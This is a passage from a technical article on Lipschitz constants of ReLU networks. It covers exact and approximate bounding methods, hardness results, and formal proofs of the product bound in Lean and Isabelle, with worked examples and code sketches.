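The mean value inequality assumes a derivative everywhere, and ReLU has none at zero. An elementary argument closes the gap, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, write it out for networks with one output. The activation patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region the network is an affine map, $F(x) = J_C\,x + b_C$. The segment from $x$ to $y$ crosses region boundaries at finitely many points $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_k = 1$. If $J_j$ is the matrix for the $j$-th piece,

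$$\|F(y) - F(x)\| \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} (t_j - t_{j-1})\,\|J_j (y-x)\| \le \max_C \|J_C\|\;\|y - x\|.$$

The argument still holds when a segment runs along a boundary, because $F$ is continuous, so the formulas of the adjoining regions agree there. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest spectral norm among finitely many matrices. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, proves the same result for networks with several outputs and any continuous piecewise linear activation, including max pooling and GroupSort, which sorts its inputs in small groups.

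The Clarke generalized Jacobian extends the idea to functions that are not piecewise linear. At a point $x$, it is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians along sequences of points that approach $x$ and where the function is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalized derivative is the interval from 0 to 1. Where the function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the Lipschitz constant on a region is the supremum of the norms of these matrices over the region. The averages cannot raise the supremum, since the norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the matrices averaged. Kinks also occupy no volume, because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem.

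Software computes Jacobians by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule even at kinks, where the result can be wrong. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ for every input, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At the origin, both units are at their kink. PyTorch and TensorFlow assign ReLU a slope of 0 there, so they return 0 for the network's slope. If they assigned 1 instead, they would return 2. Jordan and Dimakis give the related example $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $x$, and for which PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at the origin.

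They prove that such errors cannot occur in networks in "general position". Among other things, this condition rules out more than $d$ units being exactly at zero for the same input, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Randomly drawn weights fall outside general position with probability zero, but designers can still choose such weights deliberately. In a network without biases, every unit in the first layer is at zero when the input is the zero vector, which may be an entirely black image. This is harmless for an upper bound as long as the method allows every slope from 0 to 1 at a kink, because it then considers the matrices of all the adjoining regions.

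### The worked example, completed

The example network from the previous section, $N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$, has two units and therefore four activation patterns. All four occur, at the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Margin of class 1 over class 2 | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $-x_1 - 5x_2$ | $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.099$ |
| on | off | $3x_1$ | $3$ |
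| off | on | $-4x_1 - 5x_2$ | $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.403$ |
| off | off | $0$ | $0$ |

The exact Lipschitz constant of the margin is the largest entry, $\sqrt{41}$, while the product bound is 9.487. At the input $(2,-1)$, where the margin is 3, the certified radius rises from 0.316 to $3/\sqrt{41} \approx 0.469$.

The product bound was already exact for the two scores taken together, because the Jacobian of $N$ is $A$ when both units are on, and $A$ has norm $\sqrt{45}$. The bound became loose only in the step from the scores to their difference.

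The Jacobian at one input gives only a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. At $(1,1)$ both units are on, and the Jacobian's largest singular value is $\sqrt{26}$. At $(-1,1)$ the scores are 0 and 1, so the network predicts class 2 with a margin of 1, and a certifier that used $\sqrt{26}$ as a global bound would report a radius of $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.196$. But a step of length $1/\sqrt{41} \approx 0.156$ in the direction $(-4,-5)$ brings the second score down to zero, where the classes tie.

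More samples can raise this bound, but it remains a lower bound, like the gradient estimates of Tsuzuku and colleagues. Samples are still useful inside a rigorous method. Splittgerber evaluates the Jacobian at a few random points to get a starting value for an exact search, which can then discard many regions early.

### Exact search

The most direct exact method lists every region. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with the whole input space, cuts it along the kinks of the first layer, then cuts each piece along the kinks of the next layer, and records the matrix for each region. The number of regions grows quickly with the input dimension. A hidden layer of 100 units divides a plane into at most 5,051 regions, but it can divide a ten-dimensional space into as many as 19 trillion.

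Jordan and Dimakis leave the search to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over continuous and whole-number variables subject to linear constraints. Their method, LipMIP, describes both the forward computation of the network and the backward computation of its gradient. Each unit gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In the backward pass a signal $g$ gets through only if the unit is on, so the solver needs the product $y = g\,a$, which is not linear. If limits $l \le g \le u$ are known, four linear inequalities express it exactly:

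$$l\,a \le y \le u\,a, \qquad g - u(1-a) \le y \le g - l(1-a).$$

With $a = 0$ the first pair forces $y = 0$, and with $a = 1$ the second pair forces $y = g$. The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient over a chosen box of inputs. If it stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

LipMIP measures input distance by the largest change in any coordinate or by the sum of the changes, because the corresponding gradient norms can be expressed with linear constraints and the Euclidean norm cannot. A bound for the largest-coordinate distance is also valid for Euclidean distance, but it can be up to $\sqrt d$ times too large, which is 28 times for a 784-pixel digit image.

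Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact Lipschitz constant, so they could measure the error in other methods' bounds. They used networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units. Some networks distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and their slopes were bounded in boxes that extend 0.1 from an image in each coordinate. The others had ten inputs and were trained on synthetic data, and their slopes were bounded over the whole unit cube.

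| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gradients | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
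| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme value statistics. Its result was too small on one task and too large on the other, so it cannot serve as an upper or lower bound. LipLP is LipMIP with the on-off variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the product bound, because they bound the global constant for Euclidean distance, while the table measures local constants for a different distance.

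Splittgerber's ExLipBaB, from February 2026, extends LipBaB, an earlier exact method that handles Euclidean distance but only ReLU networks. ExLipBaB keeps a list of input regions, each with an upper bound on the Jacobian norm inside it, and repeatedly splits the region with the largest bound. Once every unit in a region has a fixed state, the network is affine there, and a single matrix norm gives the region's exact Lipschitz constant. The algorithm drops any region whose upper bound falls below the best lower bound found so far. The list always gives both an upper and a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so a user who stops early still has rigorous bounds. The worst-case running time remains exponential, and Splittgerber recommends the method for small models and for benchmarking faster methods.

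### Bounding all the Jacobians in a region

Faster methods enclose all the Jacobians in a region without listing the patterns. The simplest is interval arithmetic. In the example, take the box of inputs within 0.6 of $(2,-1)$ in each coordinate, so that $x_1$ lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and $x_2$ between −1.6 and −0.4. The first unit receives $3x_1$, which is always positive, so it is on throughout. The second receives $4x_1 + 5x_2$, which ranges from −2.4 to 8.4, so its slope $\lambda$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The gradient of the margin is

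$$(3, 0) - \lambda\,(4, 5).$$

Over the box, the Jacobian's first entry lies between −1 and 3 and its second between −5 and 0, so its length is at most $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2} = \sqrt{34} \approx 5.831$. This local bound certifies a radius of 0.514, which is larger than the 0.469 from the exact global constant. The radius is valid because a ball of that size fits inside the box.

The interval bound is still too large because it combines a first entry of 3, which requires $\lambda = 0$, with a second entry of −5, which requires $\lambda = 1$. Using the same $\lambda$ for both entries gives the true local constant. The gradient's length is convex in $\lambda$, so its maximum is at an endpoint. The length is 3 at $\lambda = 0$ and $\sqrt{26}$ at $\lambda = 1$, so the constant is $\sqrt{26}$. The radius becomes $3/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.588$, which is exactly the distance to the nearest tie.

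FastLip uses this kind of interval reasoning, as does DeepJ, a tool that Laurel and colleagues presented in 2022. DeepJ calculates with dual numbers, which pair a value with its derivative, and replaces both parts with intervals. A single forward pass then encloses the Clarke Jacobian over the whole region. DeepJ can also bound the effect of operations outside the network, such as rotating an image or adding haze.

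Linear bound propagation keeps more of the dependence between quantities. Shi and colleagues (2022) treat the backward pass as a second network attached to the first, and bound each quantity in it between two linear functions of earlier quantities instead of two numbers. Substituting these functions into one another lets terms that depend on the same earlier quantity partly cancel, as in the example with $\lambda$. They can also split undecided units into an on case and an off case, which tightens the bound but takes longer.

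A local bound, unlike a global one, must be recalculated around each input, and its advantage shrinks as the region grows. In Jordan and Dimakis's measurements, FastLip's bound was 63 percent too high on the small boxes around digits and 388 percent too high on the unit cube, probably because far more units were undecided in the cube.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, produces a global bound for Euclidean distance without looking at individual regions. It uses the one fact about ReLU that the product bound ignores, that its slope lies between 0 and 1. When the input to a unit changes by $\Delta u$, its output changes by some $\Delta v$ between 0 and $\Delta u$, so

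$$\Delta v\,(\Delta u - \Delta v) \ge 0.$$

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two inputs, so that the units' inputs differ by $\Delta u = W_1 \Delta x$ and the network's outputs by $W_2\,\Delta v$. To prove that $L$ is a Lipschitz bound, it is enough to find a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each unit such that

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_2\,\Delta v\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta v_i(\Delta u_i - \Delta v_i)$$

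for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta v$. The right-hand side is never negative for changes that ReLU can produce, so the left-hand side cannot be negative for them either. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression, and it is never negative exactly when the following matrix has no negative eigenvalue, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} L^2 I & -W_1^{\mathsf T}\Lambda \\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda - W_2^{\mathsf T} W_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

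A semidefinite programming solver searches for the multipliers that allow the smallest $L$.

In the example, $W_1 = A$ and $W_2$ is the row $(1,-1)$. The multipliers $\lambda_1 = 41/12$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ prove a bound of $L^2 = 41$, and the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 41 & 0 & -\tfrac{41}{4} & -4 \\ 0 & 41 & 0 & -5 \\ -\tfrac{41}{4} & 0 & \tfrac{35}{6} & 1 \\ -4 & -5 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has no negative eigenvalue, so the method finds the exact constant $\sqrt{41}$ without listing the patterns. It also has a zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector $(4, 5, 0, 41)$, so no smaller $L$ passes the test with these multipliers. The eigenvector describes the worst case in the table of patterns, where the input moves along $(4,5)$, the first unit stays off and the second unit's output changes by 41.

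As with the rescaling factors, a small program can check the matrix in exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver. For larger networks, the bound is usually larger than the true Lipschitz constant, partly because the condition ignores the biases.

The other limitation is that the problem becomes slow to solve for deep networks, because the matrix has a row for every unit in every layer. ECLipsE, the 2024 successor that Kuang and colleagues used for comparison, replaces the large condition with a sequence of smaller ones, layer by layer. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the approach to local bounds. Inside a small region, many units have a narrower range of slopes than 0 to 1, and the paper proves that narrower ranges never make the optimal bound worse. In the example's box, the first unit's slope is always 1. Using this in the semidefinite condition lowers the bound from $\sqrt{41}$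 to $\sqrt{26}$, the exact local constant.

### How hard the exact constant is

Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that deciding whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most a given number is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. Therefore, no polynomial-time method can compute the exact constant unless P equals NP.

The Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute even for simple networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study functions of the form $f(x) = \sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r \cdot x)$, which are convex and therefore easy to minimise. In any region, the gradient is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ whose units are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of the $a_r$. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ subsets, and they prove that deciding whether some subset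 has a sum of at least a given length is NP-complete.

Approximation can be just as hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, for the largest-coordinate and sum-of-changes distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor of about $N^{1-c}$ for any $c > 0$, where $N$ is the size of the network's description. Their proof encodes a graph as a network with two hidden layers. Each vertex has an input and a unit, and the unit turns on only if its input is close to 1 or above and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1 or below. The vertices whose units are on together therefore form an independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. The largest gradient norm equals the size of the largest independent set.

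Their theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, and both come with proofs in Lean.

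Jordan and Dimakis's conclusion holds without the stronger assumption. Their argument relies on the difficulty of approximating the largest independent set, which is equivalent to approximating the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to each other, in the graph with edges and non-edges exchanged. Zuckerman had already proved in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) that approximating the largest clique within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues accordingly list the Lipschitz result as NP-hardness. They add that, for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, for Euclidean distance as well, because deciding whether such a network is constant is NP-hard. A constant network has Lipschitz constant 0, and any multiplicative approximation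 would have to distinguish 0 from a positive number.

Froese and colleagues concluded that listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method, because no algorithm could run in time $\rho(d)\,N^{o(d)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\rho$ is any function. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana derived a similar limit for their convex networks. Both conclusions assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and neither paper gives an argument that avoids it. These proofs therefore no longer rule out faster algorithms, though such algorithms may still be impossible.

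A third group of results has an intermediate status. Both papers prove that computing the exact constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension $d$. This rules out algorithms whose running time is a fixed-degree polynomial in the network's size times a factor that depends only on $d$, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. Most researchers believe that they differ. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that one argument for this was that equality would give a sub-exponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Such an algorithm now exists, so that argument no longer works, but the algorithm does not prove that the classes are equal. The hardness theorems remain correct, but there is somewhat less evidence that FPT and W[1] differ, which the theorems need in order to rule out such algorithms.

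None of this makes exact Lipschitz computation faster today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters that the algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

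## Proving the general theorem in Lean and Isabelle

The layer-by-layer proof of the product bound is short both on paper and in Lean, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics, already contains nearly every step. The definitions, especially the choice of norm, need more care than the proof.

### The product bound in Lean

In Mathlib, `LipschitzWith K f` means that `K` is a global Lipschitz bound for `f`, where `K` has type `ℝ≥0` (the non-negative reals). The following sketch defines ReLU networks of any depth and their product bound.

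```lean
import Mathlib
open scoped NNReal

abbrev V (n : ℕ) := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n)

noncomputable def relu {n : ℕ} (x : V n) : V n :=
  WithLp.toLp 2 fun i => max (x i) 0

inductive Net : ℕ → ℕ → Type
  | last {m n : ℕ} (W : V m →L[ℝ] V n) (b : V n) : Net m n
  | layer {m k n : ℕ} (W : V m →L[ℝ] V k) (b : V k)
      (rest : Net k n) : Net m n

noncomputable def Net.eval {m n : ℕ} : Net m n → V m → V n
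  | .last W b       => fun x => W x + b
  | .layer W b rest => rest.eval ∘ relu ∘ fun x => W x + b

noncomputable def Net.bound {m n : ℕ} : Net m n → ℝ≥0
  | .last W _       => ‖W‖₊
  | .layer W _ rest => rest.bound * ‖W‖₊
```

`V n` is short for the space of vectors with `n` real coordinates and Euclidean distance. The function `relu` replaces each coordinate $x_i$ with $\max(x_i, 0)$, and `WithLp.toLp 2` turns the resulting list back into a Euclidean vector. The keyword `noncomputable` is needed because Lean can check proofs about Mathlib's real numbers but cannot run code that computes with them.

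`Net m n` is the type of networks with `m` inputs and `n` outputs. A network is either a single last layer, or a hidden layer followed by a shorter network called `rest`. `V m →L[ℝ] V n` is the type of continuous linear maps from `V m` to `V n`, and every weight matrix gives one. `rest` must take exactly as many inputs as the hidden layer has outputs, `k`, so Lean rejects a network whose layer sizes don't match.

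`Net.eval` computes the output. Composition, written `∘`, is read from right to left, so the weights and bias are applied first, then ReLU, then the remaining layers. `Net.bound` multiplies the operator norms, written `‖W‖₊` as non-negative reals.

The proof needs one lemma about a single layer and one induction.

```lean
theorem affine_lipschitz {m n : ℕ} (W : V m →L[ℝ] V n) (b : V n) :
    LipschitzWith ‖W‖₊ (fun x => W x + b) :=
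  LipschitzWith.of_dist_le_mul fun x y => by
    rw [dist_add_right]
    exact W.lipschitz.dist_le_mul x y

theorem Net.lipschitz {m n : ℕ} (N : Net m n)
    (hrelu : ∀ k, LipschitzWith 1 (relu (n := k))) :
    LipschitzWith N.bound N.eval := by
  induction N with
  | last W b => exact affine_lipschitz W b
  | layer W b rest ih =>
    simpa [Net.bound, Net.eval] using
      ih.comp ((hrelu _).comp (affine_lipschitz W b))
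```

In `affine_lipschitz`, the line with `of_dist_le_mul` reduces the goal to an inequality between two distances. The `rw` line cancels the bias. The last line applies `ContinuousLinearMap.lipschitz`, the Mathlib lemma that the operator norm of a continuous linear map is a Lipschitz bound for it. The proof of that lemma uses `le_opNorm`, the inequality $\|Wx\| \le \|W\|\,\|x\|$.

`Net.lipschitz` is the product bound, under the hypothesis `hrelu` that ReLU has Lipschitz bound 1 at every width. `induction` splits the proof into two cases. The lemma just proved covers a network with only a last layer. For a longer network, the induction hypothesis `ih` is the theorem for `rest`. By the lemma `LipschitzWith.comp`, the product of two functions' Lipschitz bounds is a bound for their composition, so using it twice gives the bound for `rest` times 1 times `‖W‖₊`. `simpa` then unfolds the definitions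 and removes the factor 1.

The user proves `hrelu` by formalising the coordinate-by-coordinate argument from the paper proof. Only this part of the proof changes for any other activation with Lipschitz constant 1.

The theorem gives no decimal number. Mathlib defines the operator norm as the smallest $c \ge 0$ with $\|Wx\| \le c\,\|x\|$ for all $x$, so Lean cannot simply evaluate `N.bound`. For a given matrix, the user proves an upper bound with the lemma `ContinuousLinearMap.opNorm_le_bound`, which asks for exactly that inequality. For the matrix $A$ of the worked example, the proof is a perfect square:

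$$45\,\|x\|^2 - \|Ax\|^2 = 20\,(x_1 - x_2)^2 \ge 0.$$

Hence $\|A\| \le \sqrt{45}$. Neither this step nor the general proof uses singular values. The lemma `ContinuousLinearMap.norm_adjoint_comp_self`, which in matrix terms is $\|W^{\mathsf T}W\| = \|W\|^2$, connects the operator norm to eigenvalues. With it, one can show without a singular value decomposition that the spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^{\mathsf T}W$.

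### The Jacobian route and the problem of kinks

Mathlib also has the mean value inequality. Specialised to real spaces, the global version reads:

```lean
theorem lipschitzWith_of_nnnorm_fderiv_le {C : ℝ≥0}
    (hf : Differentiable ℝ f)
    (bound : ∀ x, ‖fderiv ℝ f x‖₊ ≤ C) : LipschitzWith C f
```

Here `fderiv ℝ f x` is the derivative of `f` at `x` as a linear map. Its matrix is the Jacobian, and between Euclidean spaces its operator norm is the Jacobian's largest singular value. A local version, `Convex.lipschitzOnWith_of_nnnorm_fderiv_le`, assumes differentiability and the derivative bound only on a convex set, and gives `C` as a Lipschitz bound there.

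Both lemmas work for networks with smooth activations such as tanh and softplus. They do not apply to a ReLU network with a kink in the region, because the hypothesis `hf` is false there. Without `hf`, the lemma would be false, because Mathlib sets `fderiv` to zero wherever a function has no derivative. For example, the step function that equals 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise has `fderiv` equal to zero everywhere, including at the jump. It therefore satisfies `bound` with `C = 0`, even though it is not constant.

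The composition proof avoids the difficulty but yields only the product bound. For the sharper bound from Jacobians, Mathlib has a one-dimensional lemma with weaker requirements, `norm_image_sub_le_of_norm_deriv_right_le_segment`. It applies to a continuous function on an interval that has a right derivative of norm at most $C$ at every point except the last. A ReLU network restricted to the segment from $x$ to $y$ has a right derivative even at a kink, equal to $J(y - x)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian on the region that the path is about to enter. If every region's Jacobian has norm at most $L$, the lemma gives $\|F(y) - F(x)\| \le L\,\|y - x\|$.

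This takes more work than the product bound. The user must describe the pieces of the network formally, prove that the right derivative has the stated form, and bound the norm of every Jacobian that can occur.

### The choice of norm

The most natural Lean type for a vector with `n` real coordinates is `Fin n → ℝ`, the type of functions from $n$ indices to the real numbers. Mathlib gives this type the maximum norm, so the distance between two vectors is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate.

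If we replace `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n)` with `Fin n → ℝ` in the sketch and remove `WithLp.toLp 2`, both proofs still work, because the lemmas they use hold in every normed space and ReLU also has Lipschitz constant 1 for the maximum distance. But the theorem's meaning changes, because both distances are now maximum distances and `‖W‖₊` is the corresponding operator norm, which equals the largest row sum of absolute values.

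Using a maximum-norm bound with Euclidean distance can produce a false certificate. Suppose a layer copies one input number to 100 units, so its matrix is a column of 100 ones. Each row sum is 1, and the maximum-norm theorem correctly gives a bound of 1. But if the input moves by 0.1, all 100 outputs move by 0.1 and the output vector moves a Euclidean distance of 1, so the layer's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 10.

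Writing the weights as a matrix raises the same issue again. Mathlib gives matrices no norm by default, because several are in common use, and the user has to switch one on. For the matrix $A$ with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$, the choices lead to different numbers:

| Matrix norm | Value for $A$ | Euclidean Lipschitz bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry in absolute value | 5 | No |
| Largest row sum of absolute values | 9 | For this matrix, but not in general |
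| Frobenius norm | 7.071 | Always |
| Spectral norm | 6.708 | Always, and exact |

The command `open scoped Matrix.Norms.L2Operator` selects the spectral norm for matrices. The sketch doesn't need it because its weights are linear maps between Euclidean spaces, and those spaces determine the operator norm. When reading someone else's Lean theorem about robustness, it therefore helps to check the type of the input vectors first.

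### The Isabelle library and its Frobenius norm

Brucker and Stell developed an Isabelle library for neural networks. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites it as earlier work on importing trained models and proving safety or correctness properties of them. The library includes a theory of Lipschitz continuity, much of which is groundwork of the kind Mathlib's `EuclideanSpace` provides ready-made. It defines vectors and matrices whose sizes are part of their types, gives vectors the Euclidean norm and matrices the Frobenius norm, and proves the triangle inequality and the other norm laws.

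The main lemma for a layer concerns the map $x \mapsto xW + b$, with vectors written as rows. If $\|W\|_F \le C$, where $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, then $C$ is a Lipschitz bound for the map. In the proof, each coordinate of the output difference is a dot product of $x - y$ with one column $w_i$ of $W$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each dot product, and summing the squares gives

$$\|(x-y)W\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \|x-y\|^2\,\|w_i\|^2 \;=\; \|W\|_F^2\,\|x-y\|^2.$$

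Another lemma keeps the input fixed and varies the weights: $\|xW - xW'\| \le \|x\|\,\|W - W'\|_F$. It bounds how much rounding or retraining a layer's weights can change its output.

If the activation has Lipschitz bound $D$ on the vectors that reach it, the whole dense layer has the bound $C D$. Brucker and Stell prove $D = 1$ for ReLU, the identity and softplus. For softplus, they combine the one-dimensional mean value theorem with the fact that the function's slope, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, never exceeds 1.

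Using the Frobenius norm in place of the spectral norm keeps every bound valid but makes it larger. In the worked example, the margin bound becomes $\sqrt 2 \cdot \sqrt{50} = 10$ instead of 9.487, and the certified radius at $(2,-1)$ falls from 0.316 to 0.3. The difference is small here because $A$ stretches much more in one direction than in the other. A layer that only rotates 100-dimensional vectors has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so ten such layers give a bound of ten billion for a map that preserves all distances. Brucker and Stell's layer lemma requires $C$ to be at least the Frobenius norm, so a user who knows a smaller spectral norm cannot use it there.

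Their lemma for a whole network is weaker than the product bound. Suppose every layer maps a set of vectors $U$ into itself and has some Lipschitz bound on $U$. Then there exists a $C$ that is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network on $U$. The proof multiplies the layers' bounds at each step of the induction, but the lemma's conclusion gives no formula for $C$. Every ReLU network has some Lipschitz bound, and certifying a prediction requires a value for it, so the lemma cannot certify a prediction. Restating the lemma with the product in its conclusion should be easy, because the induction already constructs that product.

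The condition that every layer maps $U$ into itself holds automatically if $U$ is the whole space, but it usually fails for a small region around one input. For example, a layer that doubles its input violates it when $U$ is the unit ball. The lemma is therefore mainly useful for global bounds. It also requires all layers to have the same width, since the weight matrices are square at this point in the theory. Padding the matrices with rows and columns of zeros can give them the same size without changing their Frobenius or spectral norms.

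Another lemma derives the layers' Lipschitz bounds from a common limit on their weight norms. Its hypothesis about the weights is a case distinction that covers only dense layers. Isabelle gives the missing cases an unspecified truth value, so the hypothesis cannot be proved for separate input, output or activation layers. The lemma can therefore be used only for lists made up entirely of dense layers.

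### Every 1-Lipschitz map is a limit of certified networks

*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) uses Lean and Mathlib to prove a much harder theorem about the product bound. The theorem concerns ordinary feedforward ReLU networks with arbitrary depth, widths and biases, in which every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Every such network has a product bound of at most 1, so it never increases the distance between two inputs.

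The main theorem is the following. Let $K$ be a closed and bounded set of vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$, let $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^m$ be a map with Lipschitz bound 1 on $K$, and let $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a network $N$ in the class with $\|N(x) - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $K$. A corollary, also proved in Lean, is that a map is a limit of networks in the class, uniformly on closed and bounded sets, if and only if it has Lipschitz bound 1.

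One half of the corollary implies the product bound. Any network in the class is the limit of a constant sequence, so it has Lipschitz bound 1. For a ReLU network with other norms, we can choose positive numbers $\sigma_k \ge \|W_k\|$, then divide each $W_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and each bias $b_k$ by $\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_k$. The new network belongs to the class, and by the scaling rule for ReLU, the original equals $\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_K$ times the new one, so $\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_K$ is a Lipschitz bound for the original.

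The other half is surprising, because ReLU networks with this constraint cannot represent even $|x|$ exactly. ReLU bends a function by making part of it flat, and later layers may not amplify what remains. Researchers had therefore replaced ReLU with other activations. In their 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown.

Goujon's proof first reduces the problem to finitely many sample points $x_i$ in $K$. If the samples are dense enough, a network that sends each $x_i$ close to $y_i = f(x_i)$ is close to $f$ everywhere on $K$, since neither function changes much between neighbouring samples. The network first embeds each sample as $(x_i, 0)$ and must then map it to $(0, y_i)$.

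The basic operation is projection onto a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. A network can do this by rotating the space, capping one coordinate at a threshold $c$ and rotating back. Rotations have spectral norm 1, and ReLU can apply the cap because $\min(t, c) = c - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - t)$. By repeating and averaging such projections, Goujon approximates proximal maps, which come from convex optimisation and never increase the distance between two points.

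A proximal map cannot take $(x_i, 0)$ to $(0, y_i)$ in a single step. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two points before the step and $\Delta'$ the difference afterwards, it must satisfy $\|\Delta'\|^2 \le \Delta' \cdot \Delta$. In the direct move, $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ are perpendicular, so the right-hand side is zero. Goujon therefore turns the points gradually through $J$ equal angles that add up to 90 degrees. Each turn shrinks them by a factor of $\cos(\pi/2J)$, so the samples arrive at $y_i$ multiplied by

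$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2J}\right)^{J} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\pi^2}{8J}.$$

With 10 steps the factor is about 0.883, with 100 steps about 0.988, and it approaches 1 as $J$ grows.

Goujon's theorem is relevant to the dispute over whether the product bound is too loose to be useful. In the worked example, the margin has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.403$, and no rescaling of neurons lowers the product bound below 8.602. By the theorem, other ReLU networks with a product bound of $\sqrt{41}$ approximate the same margin arbitrarily closely on any bounded region. The looseness therefore comes from the chosen weights, not the function. This supports the position of Kuang and colleagues, but only in principle, because the theorem does not limit the depth or width of the network and, as Goujon points out, does not show how well such networks can be trained.

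The statement would be false with `Fin n → ℝ` and its maximum norm in place of Euclidean space. If we constrain the weights in the operator norm for the maximum distance, there are 1-Lipschitz functions that no ReLU network can approximate, as Goujon notes from earlier work.

Goujon used a large language model to help produce the construction, the Lean code and a first draft of the paper. This does not affect the kernel's check of the proof.

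### Twelve theorems about compressed transformers

Engineers can delete small weights from a language model to make it cheaper to run, but each altered matrix introduces an error that later layers pass on. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) studies these errors in models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters and supports the analysis with twelve Lean theorems.

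The theorem they use most splits a linear map $f$ into a part $f_s$ that stays and a remainder $f_r$ that goes. For every input $x$,

$$\|f(x) - f_s(x)\| \;\le\; \|f_r\|\,\|x\|.$$

By linearity, the difference on the left is $f_r(x)$, so the inequality follows from Mathlib's `le_opNorm`. The result holds for every bounded linear map between normed spaces. Basu and colleagues checked the inequality on computed values more than 4.6 million times across three models and found no violation. They note that these checks test their implementation, since the inequality itself cannot fail.

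Five of the twelve theorems concern linear maps. The other seven are inequalities between numbers, such as $K\rho < K$ when $\rho < 1$. The paper's text also differs from the Lean statement for low-rank approximation, which replaces a matrix with one built from its $r$ largest singular values. The text bounds the error by $\sigma_{r+1}\|x\|$, where $\sigma_{r+1}$ is the largest singular value left out. The Lean theorem uses the operator norm of the remainder instead of $\sigma_{r+1}$. The two are equal, but the formal proof does not show this.

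For a network with $L$ layers, Basu and colleagues state the bound

$$\|\text{approximate output} - \text{exact output}\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} K_j,$$

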